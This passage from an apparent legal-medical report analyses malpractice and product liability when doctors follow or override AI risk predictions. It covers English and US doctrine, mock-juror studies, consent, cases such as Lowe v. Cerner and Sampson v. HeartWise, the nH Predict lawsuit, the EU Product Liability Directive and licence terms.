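Row 7 will probably change first. American courts often protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, so a doctor who relied on a classifier would not need most of her colleagues to do so too. The same rule slows the change in row 6, because it also protects doctors who stay with an older practice. Doctors may be able to defend either following or overriding a prediction for a long time.

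FDA clearance or a recommendation in a clinical guideline would help an expert witness argue that the standard of care had changed. Courts would still look mainly at what competent doctors do, which could differ from one tool to the next. Most American hospitals already use predictive AI, but their doctors may not customarily follow its predictions. The randomised trials of deterioration alerts have also had mixed results, so an expert would struggle to argue that every competent doctor acts on the alerts.

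Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines that were demonstrably better at diagnosis. They worried that doctors would then lose the skills they would need if the machines got worse. The respectable-minority rule makes such a requirement unlikely soon, but a milder version of the worry seems realistic. If ward staff stop making their own estimates, they have nothing to compare the score with when their patients change.

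### English law and the more accurate machine

English law protects minority practice in a similar way. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether these were necessary, and the defendants were not negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. Since *Bolitho* (1997), such an opinion must also have a logical basis. In *Marriott* (1999), for example, a small risk of serious harm was enough to make a doctor's failure to refer a patient for tests indefensible.

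In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz argues that a doctor does not breach her duty by declining to defer to a machine that is more accurate than the average doctor, unless the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE (which issues national clinical guidance) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced this output. If all of these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the output needs a better reason than unease, such as evidence that the tool performs badly for patients like hers.

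This conclusion fits *Bolam*. As long as responsible doctors still rely on their own judgement, a doctor who does so is not negligent merely because a model performs better on average. A model that performs well on average can also fail seriously. Berz cites tests from 2025 in which hospital models missed up to two thirds of critical injuries and handled abnormal vital signs poorly.

Some of her supporting arguments are weaker. One is that a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor. That helps an unusually skilled doctor, but the law measures doctors against an ordinary competent practitioner, so the comparison with the model counts against a doctor of ordinary skill or less.

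The requirement that the doctor understand the output also seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. If several good trials showed that acting on an opaque classifier's alerts saved lives, a judge applying *Bolitho* might well find it illogical to ignore the alerts.

Berz also argues that the law cannot require a precaution that nobody can evaluate. To decide whether a precaution is reasonable, a court weighs the size and seriousness of the risk against the burden of avoiding it, and for many AI tools these quantities are unknown. A hospital that has tested its classifier on its own patients knows more about them. In the example hospital, an alert means a 30% risk of death. Suppose a 15-minute check prevents 16% of those deaths, the reduction that the Kaiser Permanente study estimated for its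 whole alert system. Staff would then save one life for about every 21 flagged patients they checked, which would take about five hours. A doctor would find it hard to justify ignoring the alert without looking at the patient, regardless of how the model worked internally.

A doctor in England therefore does not breach her duty simply by rejecting a more accurate model's prediction, but she might by refusing to look at a patient whom the model has flagged. Doctors are already in a similar position with a simpler tool, the National Early Warning Score, a points system for vital signs that NICE's sepsis guidance relies on. Departing from NICE guidance is not automatically negligent, but courts expect an explanation.

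A doctor can also breach her duty of care by following a prediction. Relying on a tool that NICE recommends is reasonable on its face, but the doctor still has to respect the tool's stated limits and weigh its output against the patient's history and test results. Berz thinks a doctor may have a duty to investigate further if the stakes are high and the doctor cannot see any reason for the output. An examination or blood test that independently supports the prediction would usually be enough.

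### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, a jury may decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment, based on the ovarian cancer case, on how jurors might judge the doctor's decision. Of the 2,060 American adults who completed it in March 2020, the team analysed responses from 1,356, having excluded the rest mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version, so the four correspond to rows 2, 3, 6 and 7 of the grid. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

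Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts usually appoint their own medical expert, so physicians' opinions matter more there than laypeople's. The average ratings are below, where higher numbers mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

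| Row | Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| 7 | Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| 6 | Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| 2 | Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Participants agreed with legal theory about row 2, which every group rated lowest, but not about the non-standard dose. In theory, the doctor who accepts that dose (row 7) is in breach and the one who rejects it (row 6) is safe. But the 2020 participants rated accepting it as somewhat more reasonable, and the later groups saw no clear difference. Tobia and colleagues concluded that American injury law is unlikely to discourage doctors from following AI, and might even encourage them to.

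The replication supports this, with some reservations. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting the non-standard dose as statistically equivalent, but their test only rules out differences larger than about half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points for the American sample. The physicians all came from four academic hospitals and may differ from court-appointed experts. In the American samples, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, which may reflect a change in attitudes or the slight change in the question's wording.

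Experiments on abnormalities missed in scans are less reassuring for a doctor who overrides an alert. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 adults judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, four of which mentioned AI.

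Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) gives results for the 652 people who judged the brain bleed case. Of those participants, 56.3% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. Only 48.8% did when they also heard that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. If the five groups were about equal in size, the 17-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The flag almost certainly hurt the radiologist's case, but the size of the effect is less clear.

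The same group's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, compared two radiologists who had both reported no bleed after an AI flagged one. The first read the scan once, knowing about the flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient (AJMC, 2026). The second read the scan both before and after seeing the flag, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. Participants blamed the second radiologist less even though he had missed the bleed twice, perhaps because he had clearly used his own judgement.

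These experiments are better evidence of what influences people's first impressions of a case than of how often doctors would lose in court. All of them used short written cases, and participants decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate and hear opposing experts. In the chemotherapy replication, participants also knew that the treatment had caused the harm, but in a real case the parties would probably dispute causation. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, although the verdict lawyers expect affects the settlement.

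None of the experiments tested a prognosis, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. A bleed is visible on the scan once somebody points it out, and the radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that jurors then find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it. Jurors may be more forgiving when the prediction was a risk of death, because nobody can point to a risk on a scan. But they may also see a 30% risk as a clear warning because they know that the patient died.

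The finding about false alarms seems the most likely to carry over. In the example hospital, 1,900 of the 2,700 alerts are false, a higher share than the participants heard about. A doctor's lawyer should want the jury to know how many alerts are false, but the family's lawyer will reply that checking the patient would have taken 15 minutes.

### Defensive medicine and workload

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. An alert gives them a new reason to do so, because it leaves a record that they were warned. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress and affected more than half of respondents.

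If doctors at the example hospital ordered a CT scan for every flagged patient, most scans would go to patients who survive anyway. Some would show harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. Few patients would sue over an unnecessary scan, but the family of a flagged patient who died without attention might, so fear of lawsuits mostly pushes doctors to do more. A prompt examination is usually better legal protection than a scan ordered without a medical reason, and it is better for the patient.

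Fear of lawsuits can also push a doctor to follow a prediction. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) mentions research in which AI prompted physicians to change their minds about treatment. Predictions are often meant to do this, but it is a problem if the doctor was right and deferred to the prediction because disagreeing would look bad in court.

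Workload makes both problems worse. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate at which radiologists read scans raises the risk of missed findings by 25%. In the Duke figures, a threshold of 1% would produce about 40 alerts a day, which would take one doctor ten hours at 15 minutes each.

The standard of care takes some account of the resources available, so a doctor who attends a cardiac arrest before answering an alert should be safe from liability. Being generally overworked is a weaker defence. A doctor who clicks through alerts without reading them still appears in the log as their reviewer. In November 2026, Utah published a draft law that would presume in some cases that a clinician who relied on AI had met the standard of care. The draft also says that a review is not meaningful if the clinician has too many outputs, or too little time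 or information, to judge the one in front of her. That is a sensible test for any hospital to adopt. A doctor who can't keep up should say so in writing to whoever sets the alert threshold.

### Telling patients that a prediction influenced their care

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* points out that patients often do not know their hospital uses predictive software. Whether a doctor has to tell them is unsettled in most places.

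American consent law is mainly about the risks, benefits and alternatives of a treatment. It does not generally require a doctor to list everything that shaped her advice, such as a textbook or a colleague's remark. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, thought the law might require disclosure of AI in a few situations, such as when it has an outsized role in the decision or the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care, but he was not certain even then. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still found the law uncertain and suggested building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Legislation can settle the question, as the Texas disclosure laws do.

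In Britain, *Montgomery* (2015) requires doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz suggests this duty could cover the fact that a tool is known to perform worse for the patient's group. If a classifier misses dying patients much more often in one group than in others, a patient in that group would have good reason to want to know before her doctor relied on a low score to send her home.

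On Berz's view, the duty probably does not arise if nobody has tested the tool on the patient's group, because there is no known risk to disclose. That follows from the case law, but it rewards a hospital for not testing. A court could reduce this incentive by treating the failure to test as a possible breach in itself.

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. This right usually does not apply when a doctor makes up her own mind. However, in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about credit ratings, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. If hospital staff always do what a score indicates, calculating that score may therefore count as an automated decision.

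There is little reason to hide an alert that leads to extra care. The doctor can tell the patient that a computer program found a pattern in their test results and that she has come to check. She doesn't have to mention a percentage, which spares patients who would rather not hear a prognosis. A general notice at admission is enough for most uses of this kind. If the prediction is an important reason for withholding or stopping a treatment, the doctor should tell the patient or family about it before they decide, so that they can question it, and should also give them her independent opinion. The malpractice insurer MedPro advises providers to record consent discussions about AI in the patient's chart (*Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent*).

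### A procedure for the bedside

A doctor who receives an alert can protect both the patient and herself with the same few steps:

1. Check the inputs and the intended population. Look for results that are missing, old or from another patient, and find out whether the developer built the model for patients like this one. The display should ideally show which inputs raised the score and warn the doctor when a patient is unlike those in the training data.
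2. Form an independent view. Examine the patient and make a rough estimate of the risk before studying the score in detail.
3. Decide what the prediction changes. If it points to less care than usual, there should be a reason for giving less care that would be good enough without the score.
4. Record the decision and the reason for it at the time.
5. Escalate if the disagreement is serious or the patient could come to harm quickly.

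Some evidence besides the jury experiments supports the second step. Berz describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. A doctor who starts from the machine's answer is more likely to repeat its mistakes. Once an alert has gone off, the doctor cannot form a fully independent view, because she already knows that the classifier flagged the patient. For less urgent decisions, such as whether to discuss end-of-life care, the hospital could hide the score until she has entered her own estimate.

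The note can be short, for example: "Alert 02:10, risk 34%. Seen 02:25. Score used a potassium of 7.1 from a damaged sample; repeat was 4.3. Comfortable, blood pressure normal. Overriding alert. Hourly observations until 06:00, call registrar if systolic below 100." This records that the doctor saw the patient, what she found, why she disagreed and what would change her mind. A note that says only "Alert noted" records almost none of this. A doctor who follows a prediction should also write down what else supported the decision, particularly if she is giving less treatment.

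A missing note can weaken a doctor's defence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out legally required noise assessments, and the Court of Appeal judged the worker's evidence more generously as a result. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a missing telephone log did not count against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Doctors have a professional duty to record their clinical decisions, so an unexplained override looks closer to *Keefe*. A hospital could accept a brief entry when the doctor follows an alert by examining the patient, and require a fuller one when she overrides a high score or withholds treatment.

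Escalation normally means calling a more senior doctor, who should examine the patient before hearing the classifier's prediction. If there is no time for that, it is usually safer to give the treatment that can be stopped later. A disagreement about whether to continue life-sustaining treatment needs a slower process that involves a second opinion, the patient or family and, if they still cannot agree, the hospital's ethics committee.

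## Claims against hospitals, insurers and developers

A doctor who examined her patient, disagreed with the classifier for a good reason and wrote that reason down has probably met the standard of care. If the patient dies, the family may still have a claim against the hospital that chose and configured the classifier, or against the developer that built it. The family has to prove different things for each claim.

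### Two routes to the hospital

The simpler route is vicarious liability, which makes an employer responsible for negligence that its staff commit at work. The family must prove that a member of staff was negligent, but not that the hospital's managers did anything wrong. The negligent person could be a doctor, the technician who connected the classifier to the laboratory system, or the nurse who was supposed to read the alerts. In England, patients normally sue the NHS trust on this basis instead of the doctor. Many American doctors are independent contractors, so a hospital is not automatically responsible for their negligence, but in many states it is if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for the hospital.

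The family can also sue the hospital for its own negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital owes patients reasonable care in maintaining safe equipment, selecting and overseeing doctors, and adopting and enforcing adequate rules. The family must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem. Other states accept this doctrine to different degrees.

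A hospital can be careless in choosing a classifier, for example by not checking whether its own patients resemble those in the training data. It can also configure the software badly, perhaps by sending alerts to a pager that nobody carries at night. Poor maintenance can lead to claims too. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Mello and Guha explain that the software's role was administrative, so the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. This helps claimants in states that cap malpractice damages or require an expert's statement at the outset. A broken data link would probably also count as ordinary negligence, but choosing an alert threshold looks more like a medical judgement.

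Monitoring may become the most important of these duties. If the example hospital's records contain 75 deaths among unflagged kidney patients and the classifier predicted 30, a court could find that the hospital should have noticed the discrepancy, even if nobody had looked. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because opaque models make flaws hard to identify. Opacity does make the cause of an error harder to find, but the hospital needs only the predictions and outcomes it already has to detect one.

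American courts generally treat hospitals as service providers rather than sellers of products, so a family would usually have to prove negligence even if the hospital had built the classifier itself.

### Three claims against a developer

In a claim for defective design, the family alleges that the product is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as intended. In a claim for inadequate warning, the family alleges that the developer failed to disclose a danger it knew or should have known about, such as poor performance in patients with kidney failure. In a negligence claim, the family has to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and was careless in building, testing or updating the model.

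Claims over defective design or inadequate warnings usually depend on whether software is a product. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* notes that most American decisions, and both Restatements that cover product liability (influential summaries of American law), suggest that computerised information is not. The closest precedent for a prognostic classifier is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), which concerned a prediction of crime. A mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey courts used to decide whom to release before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under state law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and it was neither tangible nor similar to something tangible. A company that sells a classifier could use only the second argument.

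Courts may be starting to distinguish software from the information it provides. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a display that hides missing test results could be a product defect, while a mistaken 3% risk estimate might count only as information. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds courts particularly reluctant to treat stand-alone software as a product when its role is advisory, which is how most developers describe their classifiers.

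Most states also require the family to show a reasonable, safer alternative design. McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law* describes a 2024 ruling that, under West Virginia law, the alternative must substantially reduce the risk of the injury the patient suffered but need not eliminate it. If another model would miss 150 deaths a year in the example hospital instead of 200, without raising more false alerts, the family could argue that a 25% reduction is substantial. The developer would reply that nobody knows whether that model would have flagged this patient.

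A lower threshold is a weaker alternative because it also does harm. If it raised sensitivity from 80% to 90% but cut specificity from 90% to 80%, the hospital would catch 100 more deaths but double its false alerts from 1,900 to 3,800. The family would do better to propose a small change with few drawbacks, such as a message that a test result is missing.

A warning claim can fail under the learned intermediary rule, which American courts developed for prescription drugs and often apply to medical devices. The rule lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is better placed than the patient to weigh the risk. The developer of a classifier could argue that its documentation was an adequate warning, but this argument seems weak if the documentation went only to the purchasing committee and the doctor on the ward saw just a number. Even if the warning was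 inadequate, the family must show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

Federal law sometimes blocks, or preempts, a claim under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a heart catheter that burst, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a patient could not use state law to impose safety requirements beyond those the FDA had set through premarket approval, its most demanding review. A claim that the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements can still proceed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had refused to block claims about a pacemaker part that the FDA had only found substantially equivalent to an older product. It noted that the equivalence review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

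Preemption will therefore protect few developers of prognostic classifiers. The deterioration score eCART went through the equivalence review, and the developer of a 30-day score under FDA enforcement discretion has no approval to rely on. The law is less settled for devices that the FDA authorised as a new category, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

### What 51 decisions can show

The 51 software-injury decisions that Mello and Guha studied, from a review of 803 court cases, concern both health care and other fields. The medical cases fall into three groups:

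- Software for managing care or resources had a defect, and the patient sued the developer, the hospital or both.
- A doctor or technician consulted software when deciding on care, and the patient blamed the advice or the reliance on it.
- Software inside a device malfunctioned, or somebody used or maintained it badly. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, for example, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine.

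A prognostic classifier belongs mainly in the second group. Mello and Guha found that courts disagree about claims against developers in this group. Some have let negligence claims proceed, while others have dismissed claims on the grounds that an algorithm is not a product or that a licence left decisions to doctors.

These decisions are an imperfect guide to claims about machine learning. Few involve AI, and courts appear not to distinguish it from ordinary software, so a ruling about an ordering screen could influence a later case about a classifier. Unlike faults in ordinary software, which an expert can often trace to a particular screen or instruction, a classifier's misses often have no such cause. The 51 decisions also can't show how often claimants succeed, because most settlements, and injuries that nobody sued over, don't produce written rulings.

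### Lowe v. Cerner

Michael Taylor had surgery at Virginia Hospital Center in Arlington. His surgeon used the hospital's record system, made by Cerner, to order continuous monitoring of the oxygen in his blood. She meant it to start immediately, but the software set the start time to 10 o'clock the next morning. Taylor did not get the monitoring and suffered brain damage. His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled a claim against the hospital's side and sued Cerner for $50 million. (Mello and Guha describe the order as one for medication, but it was for monitoring.)

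The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. Yeary (2020), writing on the Drug & Device Law blog, stresses that Cerner supplied a framework of menus and options, which the hospital configured itself and used for six years before the injury. According to Boranian (2022) on the same blog, the judge accepted that Lowe's experts had identified changes that would have made the software safer, but found that they had identified no standard that Cerner failed to meet.

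In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a federal appeals court reversed this decision by two votes to one. According to *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit* in Becker's Hospital Review, the majority said a jury could reasonably find two design defects that breached industry standards or reasonable consumer expectations. The majority also found enough evidence for the claim that Cerner had failed to warn users. It added that an injury can have more than one cause under Virginia law, so a mistake by the surgeon would not necessarily clear Cerner.

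The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether Cerner was liable. Its opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The decision is still encouraging for families whose complaint is about a confusing display. A display problem like this one is much easier to explain to a jury than a badly calibrated model, because anyone can repeat the surgeon's clicks and see the wrong start time appear.

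### Sampson v. HeartWise

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a heart-screening clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. The clinic ran a programme of up to 31 tests, licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. HeartWise employed no doctor to review the reports. It never received the ultrasound images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died.

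The report classified Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him in September, in effect, that he was healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition different from his father's. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the plaintiff's negligence allegations against HeartWise. The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and diagnosing patients. The case is therefore usually summarised as one in which the licence protected the developer.

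The court in Sampson's case accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for "having accurate protocols in its proprietary software". Sampson's widow lost partly because she had not alleged a failure in either, and had no evidence of one. She also had not claimed that HeartWise designed the programme negligently, and her own cardiologist said he was not criticising the company. He blamed the clinic for using a programme built for people in their fifties on a man of 29. A family that alleged, with evidence, that a classifier itself was inaccurate would therefore have a stronger case than hers, even in Alabama.

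The court also revived her fraud allegations against HeartWise, because the company's advertising promised a comprehensive screening and there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on its website when he chose the clinic. The similar allegations against the clinic failed because he had already booked his appointment when he saw the brochures there. Her negligence claims against the clinic and doctors went back to the trial court because these defendants had never asked the judge to dismiss those claims. The decision shows that a developer that protects itself in the licence can still face a fraud claim over its marketing. It does not establish that HeartWise committed fraud, or that a doctor is negligent for trusting such a report.

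### The suit over nH Predict

Insurers have also been sued over their use of predictions. In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's insurance for older people. Their families allege that the insurer used the estimates to end coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and is not used to make coverage decisions.

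In early rulings in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (Midpage, 2025), Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law preempted several of the state-law claims but let those based on the plans' own terms proceed. The plan materials said that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The families can therefore win by showing that the insurer promised a clinician's decision and did not provide one, without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate or that software is a product.

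Even an accurate estimate would be a bad cut-off for coverage. If a tool correctly predicts that the median patient of a certain kind needs 20 days of care, half of these patients will need at least that long. An insurer that stopped paying on day 20 would leave many of them without coverage for care they still need.

The court has not ruled on the merits of the case. On 9 March 2026 it ordered the insurer to disclose a broad range of internal documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

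UnitedHealth then asked to add a filed-rate defence, which would bar damages that in effect change prices a regulator has accepted. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The court allowed the change on 1 September and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026)). UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days after the ruling. At that point, the judge had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of all affected patients.

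### The European Union's new liability rules

European law will soon settle whether software is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* of the European Parliament and Council (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, says that it is, whether a hospital installs the software or uses it through the cloud. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. (The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.)

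The developer is liable even if it was not at fault if its product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. The directive's introductory recitals mention smoke alarms, which are similar to deterioration alerts. But a failure is only one factor, and the public can hardly expect an alert to predict every death. A classifier with the 80% sensitivity its developer promised is probably not defective just because it missed one patient. However, a warning in the manual does not make a defective classifier safe.

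Three parts of the directive make it easier to prove a case:

- Once a family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. One example in the recitals is a product without the logging that the law requires.
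- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the family need show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such complexity.

The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

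A licence like HeartWise's would give a developer much less protection in Europe. Under the directive, a developer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient, and a doctor's mistake does not reduce that liability. A developer that can still update its software also remains responsible for defects that arise later, including those caused by a missing safety update.

The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use. According to the recitals, products made for a publicly funded service can count as commercial. A public hospital could therefore be liable without fault for a classifier it built itself, although no court has yet tested this. A hospital that substantially modifies a bought model without the developer's involvement, perhaps by retraining it for a new purpose, can also become the manufacturer of the new version.

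Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the new German law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December. In a state that misses the deadline, a family suing a private developer may have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

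The national versions will also differ. Finland's draft leaves out the defence based on scientific knowledge, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, which could help claimants. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, but Great Britain keeps its 1987 legislation, which does not clearly cover stand-alone software.

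The directive does not help a family prove that a hospital used a sound product carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules. For now, a European family may find it easier to prove a case against the developer than against the hospital that chose the threshold.

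### One missed death in the example hospital

Suppose one of the 200 unflagged patients who die is a woman with pneumonia. A faulty software link lost a blood test result that would have raised her predicted risk from 3% to 14%, above the alert threshold of 10%. Nobody checked on her overnight, and she died in the morning. In each claim, her family would have to show that an alert would probably have saved her, in addition to the following.

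| Defendant and claim | What the family must show |
|---|---|
| Hospital, for its staff | An employee was careless, for example by ignoring an error message about the link |
| Hospital, for its own negligence | It knew or should have known that results were going missing, and did not act |
| Developer, for defective design | The software is a product, and a feasible change, such as a notice about missing results, would have substantially reduced the risk |
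| Developer, for inadequate warning | It knew or should have known that a lost result could lower the score, did not adequately warn the hospital or its doctors, and a warning would have changed what they did |
| Developer, for negligence | It owed the patient a duty of care and was careless, for example in testing how the model handled lost data |
| Developer, under the EU directive | The software was defective, with the help of a presumption if the conditions are met |

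The claim against the hospital is probably the strongest if its logs show that the link had been losing results for weeks. The best claim against the developer concerns the missing notice, because an expert can demonstrate the problem on a screen, as in *Lowe*. Both could be liable for the same death. The woman's health insurer would not be a defendant unless it had used a prediction to refuse or end her care.

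If the link had worked and the classifier had still estimated her risk at 3%, the family would need to find another fault, such as poor calibration for patients like her. Without one, their US claims would probably fail against every defendant. The EU directive would give them better access to the developer's records, but they would still need evidence that a defect was likely.

Even if the family proved a defect, their claim could fail on causation, because the average benefit of alerts is too small to show that an alert would probably have saved the patient. They would need medical evidence that her pneumonia was still treatable when the alert should have sounded.

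## Dividing the risk through contracts, insurance and new laws

When a hospital and a developer are both to blame for a patient's death, their licence agreement largely determines how much each ultimately pays, and insurance determines whether either can afford it.

### Seven terms in the licence

| Term | The hospital wants | The developer wants | How a bad clause shows itself after an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
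| Intended use | A description that covers every ward and response it plans | A narrow description, and no responsibility outside it | The hospital learns that the ward where the patient died was outside the licence |
| Final decision | Clinicians decide about care, but the developer answers for the software | Clinicians answer for every decision and its outcome | The developer blames a doctor for missing an alert that never fired |
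| Warranty of performance | A minimum performance on the hospital's own patients | Software "as is", or working as the manual describes | The classifier missed twice as many deaths as the brochure suggested, and nobody had promised otherwise |
| Indemnity clause | The developer pays for claims that arise from software faults | The hospital pays for all claims by its patients | The hospital pays the developer's lawyers as well as its own |
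| Liability cap | No cap on injury claims, or a high separate one | A cap of about a year's fees | The award is many times the cap |
| Monitoring and reporting | Prompt notice of faults and advance notice of changes | Freedom to update, with the hospital checking performance | The developer had known of the fault for months from another customer |
| Access to logs | Complete records and a right to test old versions | Confidentiality and early deletion | Nobody can establish whether the alert fired |

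Doctors should have the final say about a patient's care, and a hospital can accept a contract clause that says so, but it should object if the clause also makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of the model's score. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a similar arrangement for software that drafts medical notes, in which the vendor disclaims responsibility and the clinician reviews and signs the notes. The practice is older than bedside machine learning. Ross Koppel and David Kreda warned in 2009 that makers of electronic record systems were using "hold harmless" clauses to pass the cost of software faults on to clinicians, on the theory that clinicians should notice the faults.

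A fairer clause would make the hospital responsible for what its staff do with a score, and the developer responsible for whether the software computes and displays it properly. In the case of the woman with pneumonia whose blood test result went missing, the hospital would be responsible for the broken link if it ran the link itself, and the developer would be responsible for a screen that didn't show that the result was missing.

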